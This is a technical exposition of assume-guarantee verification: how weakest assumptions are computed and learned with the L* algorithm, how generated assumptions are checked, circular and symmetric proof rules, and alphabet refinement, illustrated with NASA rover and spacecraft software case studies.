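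The claim implies both directions of the equivalence that defines the weakest assumption. To show that the assumption accepts every safe environment, the proof interleaves a trace of the environment E with an error trace of M‖P_err that agrees with it on Σ. This works only if Σ contains every action that E shares with M or P. If Σ omits one, the two traces may differ in when that action occurs, so they may not combine into a joint run. The algorithm still returns a sufficient assumption, but one that may reject safe environments.

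### A game with hidden moves

Giannakopoulou and colleagues also describe the construction as a game in which the component tries to reach π and the environment tries to stop it. At each point, the environment chooses which interface actions to allow, and the component then takes an allowed action or a τ-step. Backward propagation finds positions from which the environment can no longer keep the component from reaching π.

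The environment cannot observe τ-steps, so it has to choose its moves based on the visible history. Each set in the subset construction contains the positions consistent with such a history. *Synthesis of Interface Specifications for Java Classes* (Alur, Černý and colleagues, 2005) sets up the same kind of game for a program that uses a Java class. The program picks a method to call, the class picks one of its possible executions, and the program observes only the return value.

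The weakest assumption is unique because the environment only has to stay out of lost positions forever to win the game. The strategy that allows every move avoiding lost positions therefore wins, and it includes every other winning strategy. The weakest assumption is this most permissive strategy, written as an automaton.

The weakest assumption depends on whether the environment may stop making calls. The 2002 construction allows this, so an environment that refuses every action is acceptable. *Algorithms for Interface Synthesis* (Beyer, Henzinger and Singh, 2007) requires that the environment always have another safe call available. Its algorithm repeatedly removes states from which every call leads to an error or to a state already removed. The resulting interface therefore excludes some call sequences that cause no error themselves but lead to one of the removed states.

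### What the computation costs

Determinisation is the bottleneck because it can turn an automaton with n states into one with up to 2ⁿ, and for some components an exponentially large assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a component accepts actions a and b in any order. Whenever it accepts an a, it may start a countdown that the environment cannot observe, and after n − 1 further actions it is ready to accept c, which the property forbids. The environment must then avoid c exactly when the nth most recent action was an a. The assumption therefore has to record which of the last n actions were a's, which takes 2ⁿ states. With n = 20, the component has 21 states and its assumption has more than a million.

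Giannakopoulou and colleagues give reasons to expect less trouble in practice. In their experiments, error propagation removed almost all the non-determinism before determinisation began. Every set that contains π also collapses into π, so nothing after it needs exploring. A narrow interface also helps because it hides more actions, which lets minimisation merge more states. These observations come from a few small models, and the countdown component shows that they can't be turned into a guarantee.

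If a component is deterministic even from the environment's point of view, computing its weakest assumption requires no subset construction. Beyer and colleagues study this case for software libraries. The direct method still has to explore the library's whole state space, which can double with each additional Boolean variable. They found this method fastest on a model of Java's stack class, whose interface needs about as many states as the library itself. A learning algorithm did better on a list iterator, because the interface has only two states and exploring the whole library was wasteful.

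The component's own state space can also be too large, because a component that receives arbitrary input may reach many states that it would never reach in the finished system. Abbasi, Ghassemi and Khosravi (2017) write in *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* that this problem is especially serious when components communicate by leaving messages in each other's mailboxes. The direct method may then run out of time or memory. To avoid this, they first close the system with a stand-in for the missing component, which sends only the replies that the other components expect, and they stop exploring a path as soon as it violates the property. On their two case studies, this produced smaller assumptions in less time than the direct method. However, the resulting assumptions cover only missing components that keep to the expected replies.

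When the direct method runs out of memory, it produces no assumption, not even a partial one. This was one motivation for learning the assumption step by step instead.

### Two NASA systems

Giannakopoulou and colleagues tried the algorithm on the control software of K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. Its executive subsystem carries out plans using several threads that coordinate through locks. The component they analysed consisted of ExecCondChecker, which monitors whether the conditions attached to a plan's actions hold, and the locks it uses. The environment was Executive, the main coordinating thread. The developers had described the synchronisation in flowcharts, which the researchers translated into LTSs by hand.

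| Property | Composed with the component | After minimisation | After error propagation | Assumption, including θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race on a shared variable | 426 states | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| No read by the checker between Executive's read and clear | 524 states | 9 | 7 | 7 |

For the race property, the researchers expected the assumption to say that the environment must hold the right lock whenever it accesses the variable. The algorithm returned a weaker assumption. While the environment holds the lock, nothing else can change the variable, so a value it reads must be the value it last wrote. Suppose it writes 3 and then reads 5 without releasing the lock. This can't happen when the real component is present, so the assumption sends that history to θ and permits anything afterwards, including unprotected access. The generated assumption therefore forbids unprotected access only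 in histories that can occur. No run of the combined system shows the difference, but an Executive with unprotected access on an impossible branch would fail the expected rule and pass the generated one.

The other property required that the checker not read a certain variable between Executive's reading it and later clearing it. A developer suspected that the code could violate this property but had not been able to produce an example. The generated assumption required Executive to acquire a particular lock before reading the variable and to hold it until the variable was clear. The design-level model of Executive satisfied this assumption, so the property held in the design. This did not show that it held in the code, since the models came from flowcharts.

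Later work partly closed that gap. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh mapped the actions in the models to program events, such as method calls and lock operations, and reused the assumptions when checking the code. In *Automating Compositional Verification*, Giannakopoulou reports that a six-state assumption for the read-and-clear property cut the memory that the Java PathFinder model checker needed by more than a factor of three. The code checked was 8,000 lines of Java, translated from 10,000 lines of C++.

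The other NASA system was the executive of Remote Agent, AI-based software that controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. In *Component Verification with Automatically Generated Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer (2005) analysed the executive's Daemon, which compares a table of promised sensor values with the actual values and interrupts the affected tasks if they disagree. The Daemon acts only on table entries marked "achieved". The assumption had 11 states and required an entry to have this mark while any task that depends on its value is running.

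The rest of the system did not satisfy the assumption. One task could bring a sensor to the right value and be suspended before setting the mark. A second task could then read the right value and start work. If a fault then changed the value, the Daemon would not interrupt any task. This tested the method on a known error, which an earlier analysis had found. Finding the counterexample took 2,142 states, compared with 6,240 for a similar one in a monolithic check. The reduction is modest, but the Daemon is small compared with the rest of the system, and the researchers expected larger gains from larger components with narrow interfaces.

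### Checking a generated assumption

An assumption can be correct and still be useless, so its output needs several checks before anyone relies on it.

If the tool itself is in doubt, safety is easier to recheck than permissiveness. To recheck safety, one composes the assumption with M and P_err and confirms that π is unreachable. For a deterministic component, one can check permissiveness by searching for a run in which the assumption reaches an error and the component does not. For a non-deterministic component, such a run does not show that the assumption is too restrictive, since the same visible trace might lead to a violation along another path. As Giannakopoulou notes, the check then requires a subset construction, the same step that made the original computation demanding. Alur and colleagues prove that the corresponding check in their setting is NP-hard.

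It also helps to check what the component can still do under the assumption, by composing the two and listing the actions that remain possible. The writer that ignores the lock passes every formal check, but only because the assumption requires its environment to stay out of the critical section forever. Alur and colleagues had a similar problem with a Java list iterator, whose first interface ruled out some methods altogether because the abstraction of the code was too coarse and needed better predicates. They let the user judge whether an interface is adequate, for example by testing typical client programs against it.

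Deadlock is a more specific version of this problem. Suppose that a component must perform b after its first a, but the property forbids b at that point. The weakest assumption permits the a and then forbids the b, so the component stops forever. The Daemon's assumption contained a state like this. The state had outgoing transitions, but those on the Daemon's own actions all led to θ, and the others involved only actions that the property had introduced. A search for states with no outgoing transitions would have missed it, so the check should instead test whether the component can still take part in any interface action.

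Giannakopoulou and colleagues offer a modified construction that removes such deadlocks. In step 3, it treats a state as an error if the component cannot take part in any further interface action once the transitions into π are removed. It then propagates errors backwards and repeats both operations until nothing changes. It does the same again after determinisation, which can expose new deadlocks. The earlier pass is still needed because determinisation can also hide deadlocks. The resulting assumption is stronger than the original, so an environment that violates it may still satisfy P but cause the component to deadlock.

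Whoever uses the assumption should also check that the environment can refuse the actions it forbids, because LTS composition lets either side block a shared action, whichever side initiates it. Suppose that a faulty controller can command a valve to open when the tank is full, and that the property forbids this. The algorithm may return the assumption that the valve does not take part in "open" while the tank is full, but a physical valve can't be relied on to refuse the command. The check therefore requires identifying which side controls the action in each forbidden transition. In the mutex example, the environment initiates all the forbidden actions (entering, leaving and releasing), so the assumption passes this check.

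If the component controls some of the forbidden actions, the fix is to treat those actions like τ in step 3 and propagate errors backwards over them too. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) does this for an aircraft's position, which a perception system can misjudge but cannot block. The faulty valve controller then no longer gets an assumption that masks its fault. If it can issue the bad command whatever the environment does, the verdict becomes "false".

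The sink state θ means that no violation can follow, not that something has gone wrong. An action usually leads to θ because the component would never take part in it, as when the environment tries to release a free lock. But step 3 also deletes states that cannot reach π, and transitions into those states end up at θ too. For example, if the environment can switch a machine off for good, and a machine that is off cannot violate the property, then "off" leads to θ even though the component accepts it.

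θ is also different from the "ignore" state in the later work on source code. There, a run enters "ignore" when it does something that the assumption forbids, and the model checker abandons it because the component has to be safe only under the assumption. When the task is to discharge the assumption, the same forbidden step counts as an error in the environment. A tool that confuses θ with either of these will skip runs it should explore or reject environments that are safe.

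The distinction matters again if the assumption serves as a runtime monitor, as Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest for unpredictable environments. Suppose the monitor on the mutex system records a successful E.release while the lock is free, which is impossible in the model. The assumption moves to θ and permits every action from then on, so a monitor that reports only forbidden actions will raise no alarm. But the event shows that the real lock does not behave like its model, so the proof no longer applies to the running system. A monitor should therefore also raise an alarm when an action that is impossible in the model leads to θ.

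## Learning the assumption with the L* algorithm

The direct construction returns nothing until it has finished. In *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) replaced it with a loop that proposes a small assumption, tests it by model checking and corrects it when a test fails. The loop stops when it proves the system correct or finds a real violation, often before it reaches the weakest assumption. The proposals come from L*, an algorithm for learning finite automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that L* has since found many uses in system design and verification.

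### The observation table

L* learns an unknown regular language U, which is a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts, over a known alphabet Σ. It needs a "teacher", a procedure that answers two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** is the string s in U?
- **Conjecture:** does the automaton C accept exactly the strings in U? If not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string that belongs to U but that C rejects, or the other way round.

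Membership queries alone would be too slow. If U contained every string except one long "password", a learner that could only test single strings might have to try almost all of them before finding the password.

In the smallest automaton for U, two strings lead to the same state exactly when no continuation distinguishes them, meaning that no string e, appended to both, puts one result in U and the other outside it. L* relies on this fact but cannot try every continuation, so it keeps a finite list of them and treats two strings as equivalent until a continuation on the list distinguishes them.

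The observation table stores the results. S is a set of prefixes, one for each state found so far, and E is the list of continuations, or suffixes. The table has a column for each suffix in E, a row for each prefix s in S, and a row for each one-action extension sa. The cell in row r and column e records whether the string re is in U. At the start, S and E contain only the empty string λ. The algorithm then works as follows:

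1. Fill the empty cells with membership queries.
2. Check whether the table is closed, which means that every row sa is identical to the row of some member of S. If some row sa has no match, it represents a new state. Add sa to S and go back to step 1.
3. Read off a candidate automaton. Its states are the members of S, and λ is the initial state. A state s is accepting if s is in U. Action a leads from s to the member of S whose row is identical to the row of sa.
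4. Submit the candidate as a conjecture. If the teacher accepts it, stop. Otherwise, extract a suffix from the counterexample, add it to E and go back to step 1.

To extract the suffix in step 4, L* finds where the candidate goes wrong on a counterexample c of length m. For any i from 0 to m, L* can run the candidate on the first i actions of c and query the state s it reaches, followed by the rest of c. For i = 0 the answer is whether c is in U, and for i = m it is whether the candidate accepts c. These two answers differ, so the answer must change between some i and i + 1, and a binary search finds such a place with about log m queries.

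Suppose the candidate moves from s to s′ on action a at that place, and e is the part of c after a. Then sae and s′e get different answers, although the table had identical rows for sa and s′. Adding e as a column gives them different rows. Since sa matched no other member of S, it now matches none and has to become a state. Every counterexample therefore adds at least one state. Rivest and Schapire introduced this way of handling counterexamples in 1993, showing that one suffix is enough to ensure progress, as *An Abstract Framework for Counterexample Analysis in Active Automata Learning* (2014) recounts.

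### A model checker as the teacher

To find an assumption for a component M₁ and a property P, Cobleigh and colleagues let U be the set of traces of the weakest assumption A_w over the complete interface with M₂. This set is unknown in advance, but one can use a model checker to answer questions about it.

To answer a membership query about a trace t, the teacher builds an LTS that can perform only t and its prefixes, checks the triple ⟨t⟩M₁⟨P⟩, and answers yes if the triple holds. This is correct because the LTS is itself an environment for M₁. M₁ satisfies P in this environment exactly when the environment satisfies A_w, which it does exactly when t is a trace of A_w.

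These queries take little computation compared with a full model-checking run, and Cobleigh and colleagues implement them as direct simulations. Many need no simulation, because if a trace can lead to a violation, so can every extension of it, and the teacher can answer no immediately. If the answer for the empty trace is no, no choice of M₂ can prevent a violation.

This also keeps the conjectures simple. They have at most one rejecting state, which no action leaves. Deleting that state and the transitions into it turns a conjecture into an LTS A that can serve as an assumption. The teacher then tests A against the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule:

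1. **Safety check:** does ⟨A⟩M₁⟨P⟩ hold? If not, A permits a trace that can lead M₁ to a violation. The teacher returns this trace, projected onto Σ, and L* has to remove it from the assumption.
2. **Discharge check:** does ⟨true⟩M₂⟨A⟩ hold? If so, both premises hold, the system satisfies P, and the loop stops. If not, M₂ can perform a trace t that A forbids.
3. **Replay:** does ⟨t↾Σ⟩M₁⟨P⟩ hold? If so, A was wrong to forbid the trace, and the teacher returns it to L* as one that the assumption must permit. If not, M₁ and M₂ can violate P together, and the loop stops with a real violation.

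In the last case, the model checker has a partial trace from M₂ and another from M₁. The tool merges them by synchronising the shared actions and interleaving the others, so the user gets a single run of the whole system that ends in the violation.

Without the replay, the tool could not determine whether a discharge check failed because the system is faulty or because the assumption is too strong. The replay is reliable only over the complete interface, because a smaller alphabet can leave out an action that would have prevented the violation.

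### Learning an assumption for the channel

In the channel example, M₁ is Input, M₂ is Output, P is Order and Σ is {send, output, ack}. L* starts with the rows λ, send, output and ack and a single column, λ. An output at the very start violates Order, so its cell gets the answer no. The other three get the answer yes. For ack, the reason is that Input cannot take part in an ack before a send, so nothing happens. No member of S has a row that matches output, so output joins S. The table is then closed. Members of S are in bold:

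| Prefix | λ |
|---|---|
| **λ** | yes |
| **output** | no |
| send | yes |
| ack | yes |
| output, then any action | no |

The rows for send and ack match the row for λ, so the first conjecture, A₁, has one state after the rejecting state is removed. It permits send and ack in any order and forbids output.

A₁ fails the safety check. The model checker finds the trace ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩, in which Input accepts a second item although nobody has output the first. Its projection onto Σ is ⟨send, ack⟩. A₁ stays in its initial state after send, so it treats the following ack like an ack at the start, which is harmless. The query for ⟨send, ack⟩ gets the answer no and the query for ⟨ack⟩ gets the answer yes, so the suffix that L* adds is ack:

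| Prefix | λ | ack |
|---|---|---|
| **λ** | yes | yes |
| **output** | no | no |
| **send** | yes | no |
| ack | yes | yes |
| output, then any action | no | no |
| send, ack | no | no |
| send, output | yes | yes |
| send, send | yes | yes |

The new column separates send from λ, so send becomes a state. The second conjecture, A₂, has two states. In the initial state, it permits ack, which leaves it in that state, and send, which leads to the second state. In the second state, it forbids ack, and either output or send leads back to the initial state.

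A₂ passes the safety check. The component Output, which repeats *send*, *output*, *ack*, satisfies A₂, so the channel is correct. The proof took two conjectures, and A₂ has half as many states as the weakest assumption.

### A more permissive Output

Păsăreanu and colleagues then replace Output with the variant that can accept several sends before it outputs anything. Learning proceeds as before until the discharge check on A₂, which fails because the variant can perform ⟨send, send, output⟩. A₂ returns to its initial state after two sends and forbids the output. When the teacher replays this trace on Input, no violation occurs because Input never takes part in the second send, so A₂ is too strong.

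L* extracts the suffix *output* from this counterexample. The new column separates *ack* from λ, because an *output* is a violation at the start but harmless after an impossible *ack*. The third conjecture, A₃, therefore gains a state that permits every action. The environment enters this state by attempting an *ack* at the start or a second *send* directly after the first.

A₃ still confuses two situations, however. It treats the point after ⟨send, output⟩ as if it were the start, where an ack is impossible. In fact Input is waiting for exactly that ack. A₃ moves to the state that permits everything, and so it allows ⟨send, output, ack, output⟩, which emits an item that never came in. The safety check fails on this trace, and L* adds the suffix ⟨ack, output⟩. That gives the final table, of which these are the rows for S:

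| Prefix | λ | ack | output | ack, output | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **λ** | yes | yes | no | yes | waiting for a send |
| **send** | yes | no | yes | no | waiting for an output |
| **send, output** | yes | yes | no | no | waiting for an ack |
| **ack** | yes | yes | yes | yes | anything is harmless |
| **output** | no | no | no | no | violation (deleted) |

The fourth conjecture, A₄, is the four-state weakest assumption. It passes the safety check and the variant satisfies it, so the channel is correct with the variant too.

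The conjectures grow in size, but they do not steadily become more permissive or more restrictive, so a later conjecture is not necessarily a better approximation. A₁ permits ⟨send, ack⟩ and forbids ⟨send, output⟩, while A₂ does the reverse. A₃ is both too weak and too strong, because it permits the bad trace above and forbids the harmless trace ⟨send, output, send, ack⟩.

### Bounds on the number of questions

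Let n be the number of states in the smallest complete automaton for U, counting the rejecting state. Let k be the number of actions in Σ, and m the length of the longest counterexample the teacher returns. L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures, because each has fewer states than the next and the final automaton has n. It needs O(kn² + n log m) membership queries.

S has at most n members, which together with their extensions make at most kn + 1 rows. E has at most n suffixes, since it starts with one and gains one with each counterexample. Filling the table therefore takes O(kn²) queries. The n log m term in the query bound covers the queries made by the binary searches, one search for each counterexample.

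For the channel with the more permissive Output, n is 5, k is 3 and m is 4. The run produced three wrong conjectures, one fewer than the maximum. Its final table has 16 rows and 4 columns, so filling it took at most 64 queries, many of which had a prefix already known to be bad.

The bound is polynomial in n, the size of the weakest assumption, but n can be large. For the countdown component from the previous section, n is more than a million, and with three actions kn² is over three trillion. L* avoids the subset construction, but it does not reduce the size of the weakest assumption. It saves work when that assumption is small, or when the loop can stop well before reaching it.

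L* may not stop early even when a very small assumption would suffice. Suppose the actual environment of the countdown component never performs the forbidden action c, although c is in its alphabet. The one-state assumption "never perform c" would complete the proof immediately, but L* can never produce it. L* targets the weakest assumption, not the simplest sufficient one, and the weakest assumption permits a c at the very start because it is harmless there. The first table already records this, so every conjecture must permit that c. Some replacements for L* search for small assumptions directly.

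### Why the loop terminates

Cobleigh and colleagues prove that their loop always terminates with the correct result. The result is correct because the loop reports success only when both premises of the rule hold, and reports a violation only when a trace of M₂ leads M₁ to violate the property.

To guarantee termination, the teacher must give L* only genuine counterexamples, meaning traces on which A and A_w differ. Both kinds of trace it returns qualify. A permits a trace from a failed safety check, but A_w forbids it. If a trace fails the discharge check but survives the replay, A forbids it and A_w permits it. As long as L* keeps receiving genuine counterexamples, it reaches A_w after at most n − 1 of them.

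If the loop reaches A_w, the safety check passes by definition. If M₂ satisfies A_w, the proof is complete. Otherwise, M₂ can perform a trace outside A_w, which by definition leads M₁ to a violation, and the replay confirms it. The loop ends in either case.

When Cobleigh and colleagues applied the loop to the K9 rover's executive, they found a violation of what appears to be the read-and-clear property from the previous section. Conjectures with one, two and three states failed the safety check. The next conjecture, with five states, passed the check, but Executive did not satisfy the conjecture, and replaying Executive's trace on ExecCondChecker produced an error. The largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for a monolithic check, but the whole process took about sixteen times as long as the monolithic check. The earlier design model had satisfied the property, so the two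 models presumably differed.

### Learning usually stops short of the weakest assumption

The loop is meant to determine whether M₁‖M₂ satisfies P, so it stops at the first assumption that settles this. That assumption is usually stronger than the weakest one, and treating it as the weakest leads to wrong conclusions.

An assumption that passes the safety check is sufficient, but an environment may fail it and still be safe, as the more permissive Output does with A₂. If a new M₂ fails the assumption, the user should therefore replay the failing trace on M₁ before concluding that M₂ is unsafe. If the replay does not violate P, learning can resume from the old table. The table's entries depend only on M₁, P and the interface alphabet, so they stay valid while these are unchanged.

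A learned assumption is also a poor description of what the component needs. For example, A₂ forbids an output after two sends. Nothing in Input or Order justifies this rule, which appears only because L* had not yet found a suffix that separates two rows. A different counterexample from the model checker, or a different M₂, could have led to another sufficient assumption for the same component.

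Cobleigh and colleagues point out that if memory runs out, the intermediate assumptions may still help developers approximate a component's requirements. This is an advantage over the direct construction, but the most recent assumption is not always the one to keep. In the run with the more permissive Output, A₁ and A₃ both permit violations, while A₂ is sufficient. A tool that stopped while working on A₃ should therefore return A₂, the last conjecture to pass the safety check.

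### Learning the weakest assumption itself

The procedure uses M₂ only in the discharge check. Learning the weakest assumption, or learning any assumption before M₂ exists, requires replacing that check with a permissiveness check, which tests whether the current conjecture forbids any trace that is safe for M₁. The membership queries, the safety check and the rest of L* stay the same. Without M₂, the complete interface is also unknown, so the user has to choose Σ.

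Cobleigh and colleagues suggest a conformance tester such as the W-method, which Chow published in 1978. Given an upper bound on the number of states in the target, it generates a finite set of test strings that will expose any difference between the conjecture and the target. The teacher can answer each test as a membership query and compare the result with the conjecture. However, the number of tests grows exponentially with the gap between the bound and the size of the conjecture. If the only bound available were the one from the subset construction, there would be far too many tests to run.

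A model checker can instead search for a trace that leads the conjecture to its error state while M₁ remains safe. But such a trace is not conclusive for non-deterministic components, and settling the question in general requires the subset construction that learning was meant to avoid.

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2009), in *Interface Generation and Compositional Verification in JavaPathfinder*, tried to handle non-determinism one trace at a time. When the search finds a suspicious trace, their tool sends it to the teacher as a membership query. If the trace is safe, it goes to L* as a counterexample. If not, the search backtracks and continues. They presented this as a way to obtain the weakest assumption for any finite component, but they later wrote in an erratum that the result is not guaranteed to be the most permissive, and Giannakopoulou now calls the check a heuristic.

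It can fail, for example, because model checkers do not explore the same state twice. Suppose that actions a and b both lead M₁ to the same safe state, but a can also lead to an error, and that the conjecture forbids both. If the search tries a first, the query shows that a is rightly forbidden, and the search backtracks. It then tries b and reaches the same pair of states. Since it has already visited that pair, it goes no further, and b remains forbidden even though it is harmless.

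Alur and colleagues accept an approximate check from the start. Their tool, JIST, uses L* to learn which sequences of method calls are safe for a Java class, without needing a client program. For Java's Signature class, which creates and checks digital signatures, a three-state interface allows "sign" only if the latest initialisation was for signing, and "verify" only if it was for verification. If JIST cannot establish that an interface is the most permissive one for its abstraction of the class, it labels the interface approximate.

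Even if an interface is approximate, every safe interface that is more permissive has more states. A more permissive safe interface would accept every string marked yes in the table, because the current interface does, and would reject every string marked no, because those strings are unsafe. It would therefore agree with the whole table, and the current interface is the smallest automaton that does. However, a slightly larger interface might be much more permissive.

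### Several components

For a system of n components, Păsăreanu and colleagues apply the two-premise rule recursively. They first treat M₂‖…‖Mₙ as the environment of M₁ and learn an assumption A₁. Checking that this environment satisfies A₁ is another verification problem with several components, so the tool uses A₁ as the property and learns an assumption A₂ under which M₂ satisfies it. This continues until only Mₙ remains to be checked against the last assumption. The tool never has to build the whole system, but every conjecture for M₁ that passes its safety check can start a new round of learning for the remaining components.

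The circular rule, which goes back to Grumberg and Long, uses M₁ twice. For two components it has three premises:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩
3. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A₂⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁‖M₂ ⟨P⟩.

This helps when M₂ satisfies A₁ only because of how M₁ behaves. Despite the name, the argument is not circular, because M₁ satisfies A₂ unconditionally. The whole system therefore satisfies A₂, which means it also satisfies A₁ and hence P. Learning works as in the recursive scheme, with M₁ as both the first and the last component.

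All these rules treat the components unequally, since one of them has to come first. In *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu looked for a symmetric rule. They show that the obvious candidate is unsound. It requires that M₁ satisfy P under A₁, that M₂ satisfy P under A₂, and that P imply both assumptions. Let P require a and b to alternate, starting with a. Let M₁ and M₂ be copies of a component that alternates a and b but can start with either, and let both assumptions equal P. Every premise holds, because each assumption prevents the component from starting with b. When the two copies run together, nothing prevents this, so the system can start with b and violate P.

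The fault is that an assumption can block the component's own bad step. Păsăreanu (2012), in *Automated Compositional Verification*, contrasts this with a sound rule by Misra and Chandy, whose premises require the guarantee to hold for k + 1 steps if the assumption has held for the first k. The component in the example fails this requirement immediately, because its first step can be b and no assumption has failed before then.

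Barringer and colleagues keep the ordinary triples and repair the rule with a different final premise. In the version that Păsăreanu and colleagues later used, the premises are:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩
3. Every trace that both A₁ and A₂ forbid satisfies P.

To see that this is sound, suppose that M₁‖M₂ had a trace that violates P. M₁ can perform its part of the trace, so A₁ must forbid the trace, since otherwise premise 1 would be false. A₂ must forbid it for the same reason. By premise 3, the trace then satisfies P, which is a contradiction. In the example, both assumptions forbid ⟨b⟩, which violates P, so premise 3 correctly fails.

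Two copies of L* learn the assumptions, each with queries about its own component. Once both assumptions pass their safety checks, the tool tests premise 3. If the premise fails, the tool replays the offending trace on both components. The system is faulty if both can violate P on that trace. Otherwise, at least one assumption forbids the trace unnecessarily, and the tool gives the trace to the corresponding copy of L* as a counterexample. As before, the process ends because the premises give a conclusive answer by the time both assumptions are the weakest. The rule extends to any number of components, with one copy of L* for each.

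Maier proved in 2003 that circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be both sound and complete, where "complete" means able to prove every correct system correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues explain that their own rules are both sound and complete, and that Maier's result does not apply to them because their additional assumptions appear in the premises but not in the conclusion. In their experiments, the plain two-premise rule was generally the most effective, although the symmetric rule completed some cases that the two-premise rule did not.

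## Choosing the interface alphabet and the split of the system

Before learning starts, someone has to decide which actions the assumption may mention and which parts of the system belong to M₁ and which to M₂. In experiments, each of these decisions has changed the running time on the same model by a factor of around a hundred, and some choices kept the tool from finishing.

### A server and two clients

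Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate the choice of alphabet with a server and two clients that share a resource. A client requests the resource, and the server grants or denies the request. After a grant, the client uses the resource and then cancels its reservation. The property is mutual exclusion, which means that a client that receives a grant must cancel before the next grant. M₁ consists of the two clients, and M₂ is the server.

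The complete interface has eight actions: request, grant, deny and cancel for each of the two clients. With all eight, L* learns an assumption with eight states. The property involves only the grants and cancellations, and with just those four actions L* learns an assumption with three states. In these states, the resource is free, held by client 1 or held by client 2. The assumption forbids granting the resource to one client while the other holds it.

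The larger assumption needs more states because it has to track which clients have requested the resource. A client that has not requested the resource cannot take part in a grant, so an unrequested grant is harmless. If the alphabet includes requests, L* has to learn this exception. The proof does not need the exception, because the real server only grants the resource to clients that have requested it.

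### A smaller alphabet gives a stronger assumption

The smaller alphabet also makes the weakest assumption reject some servers that preserve mutual exclusion. Suppose a server sends client 2 an unrequested grant while client 1 holds the resource. Client 2 does not take part in the grant, so mutual exclusion holds, and the weakest assumption over all eight actions accepts this server. The weakest assumption over the four actions rejects it, because requests are invisible in that alphabet and client 2 might have made one.

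Păsăreanu and colleagues prove in general that if Σ is a subset of Σ′, and Σ′ is a subset of the complete interface, then every environment that satisfies the weakest assumption over Σ also satisfies the weakest assumption over Σ′. The component and its environment do not synchronise on actions outside the alphabet, so a smaller alphabet allows more combined behaviours, and the assumption may have to rule out more violations.

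A proof over a small alphabet is still valid, but a reported violation may be a false alarm. Păsăreanu and colleagues show this by also dropping client2.cancel, which leaves three actions. The loop then reports a violation, based on these two traces:

| Step | Trace t of the server | Trace c of the clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | client2.request | client1.request |
| 2 | client2.grant | client2.request |
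| 3 | client2.cancel | client2.grant |
| 4 | client1.request | client1.grant |
| 5 | client1.grant | |

Projected onto the three remaining actions, both traces become ⟨client2.grant, client1.grant⟩. Trace c violates the property because client 2 still holds the resource when client 1 receives it. The server would never allow this, and in t the cancellation comes between the two grants. But the alphabet no longer contains the cancellation, so no visible action can show that client 2 has given the resource back. Leaving aside impossible histories, the weakest assumption over these three actions therefore forbids every grant to client 1 once client 2 has received one, so a server that lets the clients take turns cannot satisfy it.

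### Refining the alphabet

The right alphabet is hard to guess, so Păsăreanu and colleagues wrap the learning loop in a second loop that finds one:

1. Start with the interface actions that the property mentions.
2. Run the learning loop with this alphabet. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, the loop returns a trace t of M₂ and a trace c on which M₁ violates the property. Replay t on M₁ again, this time keeping every action of the complete interface. If M₁ still violates the property, report a real violation and stop.
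4. If it does not, the alarm was false. Project t and c onto the complete interface, compare them, add actions on which they differ and go back to step 2.

They tried three heuristics for step 4. AllDiff adds every action that occurs in one trace but not in the other. Forward reads both traces from the beginning and adds the two actions at the first position where they disagree. Backward does the same from the end.

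For the traces in the table, AllDiff adds client2.cancel, which is exactly the missing action. Forward adds the two requests, and Backward adds client1.request, so both need at least one more round. (The loop would not normally get into this situation, because step 1 already includes all four actions of the property.)

Forward and Backward add at least one new action every round, so there cannot be more rounds than interface actions. The two traces agree on the current alphabet, so where they first disagree, at least one of the two actions must come from outside it. AllDiff can fail to add an action. Suppose t is ⟨a, x, b⟩, c is ⟨x, a, b⟩, and x is the missing action. Both traces contain the same three actions, so AllDiff finds nothing to add. The published proof of progress does not cover this case, and a tool that uses AllDiff should switch to one of the other heuristics when it occurs.

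After each round, the tool starts L* again with an empty table. This wastes some work, since every "yes" in the old table would still be correct for the larger alphabet and only the "no" answers can change. Păsăreanu and colleagues left reusing old answers to future work.

Chaki and Strichman independently developed a version that starts from an empty alphabet. After each false alarm, it computes the smallest alphabet that would have prevented all the false alarms so far, which is an NP-hard problem. The three heuristics take much less computation but may add actions that the proof does not need. Neither method can add an interaction that is missing from the models.

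### What refinement saved

The idea came from a study of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Their flight software has 11 threads, for tasks such as driving, imaging and communicating with Earth, and an arbiter controls the threads' access to 15 shared resources. In *Towards a Compositional SPIN*, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou checked a model with five of these threads, called users, for the property that the rover never drives and communicates at the same time. They restricted the assumptions by hand to the actions in the property, and the compositional check then needed far less memory than a monolithic one.

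Păsăreanu and colleagues later repeated the experiment with automatic refinement, using the Backward heuristic. They applied the two-premise rule recursively, so that each component was a single user or the arbiter. They limited each run to 30 minutes and 1 GB of memory.

| Users | Largest assumption, no refinement | Largest assumption, refinement | Time with refinement | Monolithic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
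| 2 | 40 states | 6 states | 1.6 s | 0.02 s |
| 3 | 501 (unfinished) | 8 states | 4.8 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 273 (unfinished) | 10 states | 13.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 200 (unfinished) | 12 states | 35.2 s | 27.7 s |
| 6 | 162 (unfinished) | 14 states | 91.8 s | out of memory after 600 s |

The figures for unfinished runs are the sizes the assumptions had reached when the run hit a limit. They presumably fall as users are added because each step takes longer and the run gets less far. When Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the three-user model into just two components, the run without refinement also hit its limit, by which point the assumption had 377 states. The largest assumption with refinement had 8 states.

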